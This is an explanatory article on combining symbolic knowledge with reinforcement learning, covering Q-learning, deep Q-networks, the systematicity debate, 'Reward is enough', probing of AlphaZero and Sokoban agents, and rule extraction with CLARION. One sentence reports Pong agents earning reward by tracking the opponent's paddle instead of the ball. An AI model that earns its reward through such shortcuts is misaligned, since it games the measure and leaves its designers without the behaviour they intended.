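# Subsymbolic reinforcement learning and symbolic knowledge

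## Reinforcement learning and the difference between symbolic and subsymbolic representations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the agent receives a numerical score rather than a correct answer, and it adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. What it has learned is usually stored in a neural network, a large mathematical function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. Symbolic knowledge, by contrast, consists of separate pieces that each stand for something, as in the rule "if you hold the key, go to the door", which a person can read, dispute or delete. Researchers have tried for decades to combine the two, partly in the hope of building agents that people can understand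 and direct more easily. Most of their experiments use small agents trained from scratch on games or simulated control, so the results may not hold for larger systems.

### Learning from reward

In a small game, an agent moves around a grid that contains a key, a locked door and a pit. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the door with the key and loses 10 for falling into the pit. Either event ends the game, and every other move earns nothing. The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, which in this game is the cell it occupies and whether it holds the key. The state has to include the key because it must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. The *actions* are the four moves, and the *reward* is the number that follows each one.

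The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of rewards over one play of the game (an episode), usually with a discount on later rewards:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.9, opening the door on the third move is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 points. A *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, however the agent stores it. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. An agent with the right Q-values would need nothing else to choose its actions, since it could always take the one with the highest Q-value.

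Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, finds these values by keeping a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each move the agent sees the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is a new estimate of the move's value, the bracket is the error in the old entry, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that error to correct at once. Suppose the agent holds the key and stands two cells to the left of the door, and the table has 2 for moving right. It moves right, earns 0, and arrives next to the door, where the best entry in the table is 6. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, the error is 3.4, and the entry rises to 2 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 3.7. The true value is 9, because the next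 move earns 10, discounted by a tenth. Repeated visits push the entry towards 9, and value spreads backwards from the door one cell at a time. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges on the true Q-values.

A table for a grid of 100 cells needs only 800 entries. A video screen has far too many possible states for a table, which would also treat two screens that differ by a single pixel as unrelated. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network that takes the last four frames of an Atari game, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value per action. Training uses the same error as before. The algorithm computes the fresh estimate, compares it with the network's output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared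 difference. The layer sizes imply roughly 680,000 weights, and each adjustment can also change the output for many other screens, which allows the network to generalise but makes it impossible to correct one entry at a time.

The network beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. By 2015 the method covered 49 games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how it had also been stabilised by using a frozen copy of the weights, updated occasionally, to supply the targets so that the targets do not shift at every step. The designers used the same architecture for every game, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

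Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a preference for each action, and a formula known as softmax turns the preferences into probabilities (the exponential of each preference, divided by the sum of all the exponentials). In the simplest version the weights $\theta$ then change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

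where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action the agent took. In words: make that action more likely if a positive return followed, in proportion to the return, and less likely if the return was negative. Preferences are stranger objects than Q-values. Adding 1,000 to all of them changes no probability, so a preference of 3.7 means nothing by itself, while a Q-value of 3.7 is a forecast of points.

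### What "symbolic" and "subsymbolic" mean

The classic definition of a symbol system comes from Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. A *physical symbol system* has symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures of physically related symbols, such as symbols next to each other. It also has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.

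Newell and Simon add some requirements. What a symbol may designate is not fixed in advance. The system must have expressions for every process it can carry out, and it must be able to create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions stay the same until something modifies or deletes them, and the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of them. A general-purpose computer running the programming language LISP comes very close to this description.

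They proposed that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2024) reports that the success of deep learning has made the importance of symbol manipulation highly contested. The definition is useful even if the hypothesis is false, but it does not mention a human reader. Designation relates an expression, a system and an object, so a system could meet every requirement with expressions that no person could understand.

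In reinforcement learning the expressions are often predicates and rules. A *predicate* is a property or relation that is true or false of objects, such as `has_key(player)` or `left_of(player, door)`. A *rule* connects predicates to a conclusion. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) defines a symbolic policy as a set of rules of the form $a \leftarrow f_1, \dots, f_n$, which one reads from right to left: if all the conditions $f$ hold, take action $a$. For the game above, one rule might be

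`move_right ← has_key(player), left_of(player, door)`

Predicates apply to objects, but a screen supplies only pixels. Many symbolic agents therefore work from an *object-centric state*, a list of the objects in the scene with properties such as type and position (for example, player in column 3, door in column 5). Checking `left_of(player, door)` then takes one comparison of column numbers. The same predicates and objects can also be reused in other rules. Replacing `has_key(player)` with `lacks_key(player)` and `door` with `key` gives a sensible rule for the first half of the game, so the agent doesn't have to learn that rule from scratch.

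Smolensky (1988) gave the word "subsymbolic" its standard sense in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (connectionism is the study of cognition through neural networks). In the symbolic approach, he writes, symbols both refer to external objects and undergo symbol manipulation. Networks have finer-grained constituents that he calls *subsymbols*, which are the activities of individual units and take part in numerical computation. A single symbol in a symbolic program corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. The network's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units. In one network that learned English past tenses, the word "go" was represented by a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

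Smolensky concluded from this that a complete, formal and precise account of such a system is generally tractable only at the level of the units, and that an account in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared the two accounts to quantum and classical mechanics. If he is right, any short list of rules extracted from a trained network will be at best a good approximation. But this was a hypothesis about human intuition, and he thought substantial testing was at least a decade away. It does not rule out that some units in a trained game-playing network have meanings we can name. John McCarthy, who designed LISP and helped found the symbolic tradition, called a subsymbolic level "plausible enough to be worth exploring" in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987).

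### Four properties and some hard cases

Some authors use a looser distinction. In *Online Vision- and Action-Based Object Classification*, Steinert, Hoefinghoff and Pauli (2015) call knowledge symbolic if it is explicit, as in a graph, and subsymbolic if it is implicit, as in a neural network. Their robot uses both to sort apples and toy blocks into a fruit basket, a toy box or a rubbish bin, and a person rewards or punishes each choice. Two small networks classify colour and shape, and a graph records the categories of object met so far, with the actions that earned a reward for each. A person can read the graph, but the reliability of its colour labels depends on the colour network, which in tests was right only about 77 percent of the time when it classified something as brown. The problem of how a symbol is tied to the thing it stands for is called the symbol grounding problem.

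"Explicit" covers at least four properties, and they can come apart:

- **Discrete units.** The representation consists of separate items, each of which is either present or absent.
- **Recombination by rules.** Parts of one expression can go into another, and the result is again a well-formed expression.
- **A meaning a person can state.** Someone can explain, in terms of the task, what an item stands for.
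- **Local editing.** Someone can change one item and thereby change one piece of behaviour and no other.

Newell and Simon's definition includes discrete units and their recombination. The idea that symbols have meanings a person can state comes from Smolensky's description of the symbolic approach, in which symbols refer to essentially the same concepts that people consciously use for the task. Newell and Simon's requirement that a system can modify any expression does not guarantee local editing, because it concerns what is stored and does not specify how a change affects behaviour. One can also overwrite a single weight in a neural network, but that weight may affect what the agent does in a great many states.

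| Representation | Discrete units | Recombination by rules | Meaning a person can state | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over predicates | yes | yes | yes, if the predicates fit the scene | mostly |
| Weights of a neural network | no | no | rarely | no |
| Table of Q-values | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Decision tree over raw pixels | yes | yes, in form | only about pixels | yes, but hard to aim |
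| Program with thousands of fitted constants | statements, not constants | yes, in form | statements, perhaps | rarely |
| A language model's written reasoning | yes | yes | yes | uncertain |

A table of Q-values does not fit neatly into either the symbolic or the subsymbolic category. Núñez-Molina and colleagues classify Q-learning as subsymbolic, along with breadth-first search, which involves no learning. They count a planning method as subsymbolic if it needs no description of the task in a formal language. By Smolensky's standard, though, a Q-table is hardly subsymbolic. Each entry has its own meaning (such as the expected return of moving right from this cell with the key), and overwriting one entry in a finished table changes the choice of action in at most one state. But the entries have no parts. The entries for cell 17 with the key and cell 18 with the key therefore have no component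 in common, and what the agent learns about keys in one cell is of no use in the next. This lack of structure is a reason to group the table with neural networks, but the grouping is misleading about whether a person can find and fix a mistake.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, and each path through it amounts to a rule. When the tests concern objects, the tree may be easy to follow. If they instead use the 28,224 pixel values that Mnih and colleagues fed to their network, one test might check whether the pixel in row 31 and column 40 is brighter than 112. That test is easy to understand, but its relation to objects such as keys and doors is unclear. Although changing the action at the end of one path affects only the screens that reach it, the person making the change can't easily tell which game situations those screens show.

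Smolensky pointed out that a symbolic program can simulate a neural network exactly, but its symbols then stand for activation values and connection strengths, which have no meaning in terms of the task. So writing a policy as a program does not guarantee that its symbols are meaningful in the task. A reader can check and adjust `if distance(player, pit) < 2 then turn_back`, but a program whose single statement adds up 5,000 weighted pixels is a small neural network in another notation. Programs between these extremes can be judged by how much of their behaviour a second programmer could rebuild from the text with all the constants deleted. If the programmer could rebuild hardly any of it, the knowledge was in the constants.

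Large language models often write out steps of reasoning before they answer. The words in these steps are discrete, grammar allows them to be recombined, and a reader can state what they mean. It is less clear whether the steps can be edited locally. A person can delete one step and let the model continue, but the weights still produce the next words, so the model may reach its old answer without the missing step or change other things as well. Whether the written steps describe the computation behind the answer is also an empirical question. They may or may not determine the answer in the way that a rule in a rule-based policy selects the action.

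Arguments for symbols therefore need to be more specific than they often are. Symbols make an agent easier to understand only if a person can state what they mean, and easier to correct only if a person can also edit them locally. Logical notation or program text doesn't guarantee either property.

### Where symbols can enter a reward learner

An agent can use symbols in one place and a neural network everywhere else. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) lists purposes for logical knowledge in reinforcement learning that run from guiding exploration to keeping an agent's path safe. In the game with the key, the door and the pit, such knowledge could enter at five points:

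- **State description:** in place of pixels the agent receives a list of objects and true predicates, such as `has_key(player)`, and learns its Q-values or its network weights from those.
- **Policy:** rules such as `move_right ← has_key(player), left_of(player, door)` choose the action themselves, or advise a network that does.
- **Goal:** a small state machine moves from "no key" to "has key" to "door open" as the agent reaches each item, and pays out reward along the way.
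- **Plan or model:** a written description of what each action requires and brings about lets a planning program work out "fetch the key, walk to the door, open it" before the agent has moved at all.
- **Constraint:** a condition on each action rules out stepping right when the pit is there, as in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent may try an action only if its precondition holds, even though the state arrives as an image.

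## Whether learning from reward needs built-in symbols

A designer supplies the symbols at each of these five points. That work may be unnecessary if a network can develop equivalent knowledge from reward alone. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this for decades with little evidence about what trained networks contain. More recently, researchers have looked inside networks that learned chess and box-pushing puzzles by trial and error, and some of what they found looks a lot like symbols.

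### The systematicity argument

The classic case for symbols comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were writing about human minds, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs".
2. Symbols explain this. If a thought has parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged, then a mind that can build one of these thoughts can build the other.
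3. Neural networks have no such parts. They have units that activate one another, and a network could have a unit for "dogs chase cats" and none for "cats chase dogs".
4. So neural networks are not good models of the mind.

Someone could build a network whose representations have parts. But Fodor and Pylyshyn held that such a network merely implements a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program, and that the symbols still explain thought. A later paper, *Connectionism and the language of thought*, describes this as a potentially devastating dilemma for connectionists, then argues that it rests on a misunderstanding.

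Some critics of the argument replied that people are less systematic than its first premise requires. Others denied that networks lack structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to represent structure in neural networks and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

Smolensky supplied a general recipe in 1990. Take the fact `left_of(player, door)`. Adding a vector (a list of numbers) for the player to a vector for the door won't do, because addition ignores order, and `left_of(door, player)` would get the same code. In a *tensor product representation*, each position in the expression also has a vector, called a role, and each object is multiplied by its role before the results are added. Let the player be (1, 2), the door (3, 1), the role "on the left" (1, 1) and the role "on the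 right" (1, −1). Multiplying every number in the object by every number in its role gives a small grid, and the code for the whole fact is the sum of the two grids:

$$\text{player}\otimes\text{left}+\text{door}\otimes\text{right}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the objects gives a different grid, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). Multiplying each row by the "left" role and dividing by 2, the role's squared length, recovers the object on the left. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the object is (1, 2), the player. The player can be recovered exactly even though no single number in the grid means "player", since each of the four numbers depends on both objects.

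Networks can have structured representations, but ordinary training may not produce them, and for a long time the evidence was discouraging. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that new architectures alone did not solve the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. Scale helped, and so did meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks that each require it to recombine familiar parts. Language models now show much of the behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required symbols. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

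Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is no longer good evidence that human minds work by manipulating symbols. But they qualify this by noting that these networks all learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as natural language, computer code and mathematics. The symbols were therefore in the data, even if nobody built them into the network.

They also left open the possibility that networks produce this behaviour by implementing symbol systems internally. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that idea in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy is an author of both papers). They trained a second model, which could only form tensor products, to imitate the vectors inside a target network, then replaced the originals with the imitations. The target network's behaviour changed little, if at all. This worked for small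 networks that manipulate lists and for seven language models. They could also edit the structure. After a network had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematic behaviour needs structured representations, a designer does not have to build them in. However, McCoy and colleagues studied list tasks and language models, and a reward provides much less structure to learn from than a large body of text.

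### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that reward can produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. To minimise its hunger, a squirrel in a forest has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and decide where to hide more. Silver and colleagues argue that in an environment that rich, any behaviour that maximises reward must exhibit perception, memory and planning, so nobody needs to define a separate goal for each ability. They conjecture that an agent could learn by trial and error to maximise reward well enough for these abilities to emerge.

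"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game. It found new opening sequences in Go and learned to play safe when ahead, although neither was rewarded directly.

It is nearly true by definition that an agent that masters a rich environment has rich abilities. If no agent can master an environment without a memory, then an agent that has mastered it has a memory. The thesis therefore depends almost entirely on the conjecture that learning will lead to mastery. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that its authors repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. An agent may also earn its reward without using the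 ability in question, as when agents trained on the video game Pong learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

Other critics object to the reward itself. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted mixtures of several objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. For example, a delivery robot might earn 3 points for either a fast, reckless trip or a slow, careful one, and it could not distinguish them from the number alone. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, goes further and traces the whole idea to *Homo economicus* and to a radical form of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reinforcement.

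The hypothesis that reward is enough implies very little about symbols, even if it is true. Silver and colleagues define knowledge as information internal to the agent, which may be contained in the parameters of its functions. They also accept that some knowledge may have to be innate, since a newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about them. One could therefore accept the hypothesis and still build predicates or rules into an agent.

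AlphaZero learned from reward how to play chess well, but its input, output and search all presupposed the game's pieces and rules. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose input has a separate 8 × 8 grid of zeros and ones for each type of piece on each side. Its output covers 73 possible moves from each square, including the eight knight moves, and a tree search runs 800 simulations before each move in self-play.

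### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", had made a more practical argument two years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. In his view, computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the general methods overtake the hand-crafted ones.

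He adds that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so designers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only the methods an agent needs to discover such things. If he is right, a hand-made object-centric state is a mistake, because it helps today but will hinder progress later.

The argument generalises from past cases, and its scope is uncertain. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that computation plus general methods "keeps winning" but asks which problems this holds for and what to do about the rest. One plausible limit is how much an agent can practise. Unlike a surgical robot, a simulated agent can make hundreds of millions of moves and lose as often as it needs to.

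Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that human ingenuity had not gone away, because people still design the networks. This applies to the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues. Its designers made it convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position on the screen, and so built in the assumption that a ball is the same thing on the left and on the right. Language models are an awkward case for both sides because they owe their success to enormous computation, as Sutton would predict, and also to trillions of words of human writing.

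Sutton criticizes building in knowledge by hand, but an agent can get symbols in other ways. A computer can search through millions of candidate programs, a general method that improves with computation, and language models can now write code and propose concepts. Sutton also judges methods by their performance, while a designer who wants a rule that an inspector can read may accept a lower score to get one.

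### Human concepts in AlphaZero

None of these arguments settles what a network contains after it has learned from reward. McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's chess network with *linear probes*. They first wrote down each human concept as a function of the board. The concept "bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Then they took the activations $z$ of one layer, a list of 16,384 numbers, and looked for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

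$$w \cdot z + b \approx c$$

where $c$ is the value of the concept. (For yes-or-no concepts they turned the result into a probability.) A penalty on large weights forces the probe to use only a small part of the layer. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. If such a simple formula can predict a concept, the network has already done most of the work of computing it.

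Probes could decode many concepts from the trained network. One of the hardest was the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. After ten layers, a probe predicted this evaluation with an $r^2$ above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Early in training, the $r^2$ was very low. Predictions of many concepts began to improve at around 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run gave a similar history. A probe could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with accuracy that rose through the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Some concepts, disproportionately those involving pawns, never became decodable.

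A successful probe shows that the information is there in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. Suppose that the pit in the game with the key and the door always lies just below the key. A probe for "the player is near the key" could then score well by reading activations that the network uses only to avoid the pit. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero on the board game Hex, makes the same point and adds behavioural tests, which are positions where the right move requires a particular concept.

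The other way to find out is to change the activations and see what the agent does. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme to find a vector for each theme, then shifted AlphaZero's activations in that direction. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on the theme, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had best distinguished the theme in new positions. At least some of these concepts therefore influence its moves.

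Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that people don't have. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected, and found vectors that separated the two. They discarded the 97.6 percent of vectors that did not help a weaker version of AlphaZero to learn. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because they weren't novel enough. Four chess grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. The experiment had four players, 36 to 48 puzzles each and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the players improved by learning the concepts, getting used to AlphaZero's style or being lucky with the puzzles. Still, one grandmaster who had missed all four puzzles on a concept later solved two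 of four new ones, and the researchers could describe that concept only loosely, as a mixture of improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's.

### Learned plans in Sokoban and chess

Better causal evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a network that had learned the game from 250 million moves had also learned to plan. Its designers had given it no planning procedure and no model of what its moves would do.

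Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. For each square, the facts were which way the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never) and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. The input doesn't contain these facts, because they concern the future. A probe given only the 32 activations for a square predicted them far better than a probe given the board. When the researchers drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate if the agent had to stand still for five steps while its network kept computing.

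To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ stands for the activations at a square and $w_k$ for the vector for the fact to be written there. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The table gives the success rates, with the rates for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

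| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes the box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied greatly between vectors, so a change of route alone is weak evidence. But the gap in the third layer is large and hard to explain unless the agent uses something like a plan.

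Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that probes are not necessary. They analysed a similar Sokoban network with 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square of the board, and labelled most of the channels by inspection. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. They classed 59 channels as storing the plan. Erasing the memory of those channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the difference is not due to the number of channels.

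They also found weights that extend a path by one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, the same weights carry a negative value back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers edited the network much as one might edit a program, although they needed a detailed analysis of one small network to find out what to edit.

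These networks are unusually well suited to the purpose because their activations form a grid that matches the board and they repeat the same computation several times before each move. Both features make plans easier for the networks to learn and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

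Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine trained through self-play, allows a partial check on a bigger network. The version studied has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) ran the network on two boards that differed in a small but important detail, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. Copying the activations for the square where a piece would land two moves later often had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of next move, so the network represents future moves and uses them.

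Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They determined which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles that it solved in a middle layer but got wrong at the end. Its look-ahead worked normally on these puzzles, but in most cases it dropped a forcing move, often a sacrifice, for a quieter one. When the researchers pushed its activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. A complete and correct description of the look-ahead mechanism would therefore have mispredicted the network's final move in thousands of positions. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing what can override its plan as well as the plan itself.

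### What would count as a symbol that emerged

If a researcher identifies a pattern of activity in a trained network as a symbol, it still matters whether the symbol was built in or emerged during training. AlphaZero's input has a grid for bishops, so a pattern for "bishop" in a later layer is just a copy. A language model's pattern for "subject of the sentence" is harder to classify, because nobody programmed it but the model learned from people who use grammar. A pattern for "a box will leave this square to the right" is a stronger example of an emergent symbol. The input doesn't contain that fact, and the network learned it only because it helped earn reward.

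To count as a symbol, the pattern must also designate something, in Newell and Simon's terms, and be recombinable. The interventions support designation, since the agent usually acts as though it had planned to push right when researchers write "push right" on a square. Whether the pattern can be recombined is much less clear. The Sokoban networks can represent "right" at any square, but their designers built in that reuse by applying the same weights at every square. A more demanding test would use combinations that never occurred in training. For example, researchers could train an agent on boxes of several colours, without ever requiring it to push a red one upwards, and then write "red box, up" into its activations. McCoy and colleagues did something similar for language. They fitted their tensor-product model to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the model correctly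 handled sentences in which it was.

Some researchers would require more of a symbol. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) proposes that symbols are mainly tools for communication between agents, and that they describe the neural activity that produces thought. By that standard, a pattern that only one network uses could at most serve as the basis for a symbol. The chess concepts of Schut and colleagues come closer because people may have learned some of them, though from example positions, without words or rules.

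The Sokoban patterns are the best candidates among these networks, but they still fall well short of a rule like `move_right ← has_key(player), left_of(player, door)`. They represent what the agent plans to do on its current board, while the rule states a condition that holds on every board. Such a condition is implicit in the network's weights rather than explicit in its activations, so a person has to extract it to read it.

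## Extracting rules from a trained learner

*Extraction*, in the strict sense, means reading rules out of values that an agent has already learned. In the game with the key, the door and the pit, someone could notice in the finished Q-table that moving right has the highest entry wherever the agent holds the key and stands to the left of the door, and write down `move_right ← has_key(player), left_of(player, door)`. In *distillation*, researchers record which actions a trained network (the teacher) chooses in many states, then train a readable model (the student), such as a decision tree, to make the same choices, without looking at the network's weights. An agent can also learn rules directly from reward, with no network to copy.

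The terms are used loosely, and papers on distillation often call it "policy extraction". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 34 works that fit a readable model to a trained policy and 54 that make the policy understandable from the start.

### CLARION: rules from successful actions

CLARION is a model of human skill learning that extracts rules while its network is still learning. *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) contrasts it with models in which a learner starts from explicit instructions and turns them into habit. The paper cites experiments in which people became good at a task before they could explain how they did it.

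The bottom level of CLARION is a neural network that learns Q-values, and the top level is a set of rules. For each action, CLARION computes a weighted sum of the Q-value and the rules' verdict (1 if a rule recommends the action, 0 if none does). It then picks an action at random, with higher sums more likely. After the move, the network learns in the usual way, and CLARION adds a rule if no existing rule covers the step and

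$$r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a) > \text{threshold}$$

The left side is the error that Q-learning uses to correct its estimates. In the earlier example, the agent held the key two cells from the door and moved right, and the error was 3.4. With a threshold of 1, this step would create the rule "in column 3 and row 2, with the key, move right". Once the Q-value is accurate, the same move produces an error near zero and no new rule. So with a positive threshold, a rule shows that an action went better than the network estimated, not necessarily that the action was good.

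The new rule applies to exactly one state. To decide whether to widen it, CLARION counts the good and bad results ($P$ and $N$) of the action under the rule's condition and under slightly different conditions. It compares two conditions $A$ and $B$ by

$$IG(A,B)=\log_2\frac{P_A+1}{P_A+N_A+2}-\log_2\frac{P_B+1}{P_B+N_B+2}$$

Suppose that moving right went well 7 times out of 8 under the rule's condition, and 19 times out of 48 across all states. Adding 1 to each count of successes and 2 to each total gives 8/10 and 20/50, so the measure is $\log_2 2 = 1$. If that is high enough and a wider condition, such as "column 3 or 4", scores better, CLARION widens the rule. If the measure is too low and a narrower condition would score better, CLARION removes a value from the condition. It deletes a rule that no longer matches any state.

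Sun and colleagues compared CLARION with people who steered a simulated submarine through 60 mines, using gauges for sonar, fuel, and the direction and distance of the target. The mines moved to new places in every episode. Some people also had to talk through replays of their attempts, and others had to sort spoken words into categories while they steered. The researchers assumed that talking strengthens explicit learning and that a second task weakens it, so they simulated talking by making CLARION learn rules more readily and replaying past episodes to it, and simulated distraction by making it learn rules less readily. Moderate talking helped both the people and the model, and distraction hurt both. People who had to talk through 15 of their 25 episodes succeeded 10 percent of the time, against 33 percent for those who talked less, and CLARION reproduced this drop when the researchers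 lowered its thresholds for learning rules even further.

The learning curves of people and the model had correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 across three of the conditions. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each experiment compared ten people with ten runs of the model, any two curves that rise with practice will correlate, and the researchers changed the thresholds to suit each condition. The results do suggest that the rules helped the model, since it did worse when it learned fewer of them. Killian and Sun (2025) still use the approach in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models*, which puts a language model in CLARION's bottom level and extracts rules about short sequences of words to predict personality from essays.

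### When to switch from values to rules

CLARION uses rules and Q-values together on every move. Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner (2016), in *When Should Learning Agents Switch to Explicit Knowledge?*, studied an agent that learns a Q-table for a while, extracts rules from it and then acts on the rules alone. They used two grid worlds of 8 × 6 cells, which give a Q-table of 192 entries. In the first, the target lies seven steps due east of the start and the agent loses one point per step, so the single rule "go east" solves it. In the second, a swamp lies in the way, where the agent loses 100 points per step, and the best route takes nine steps.

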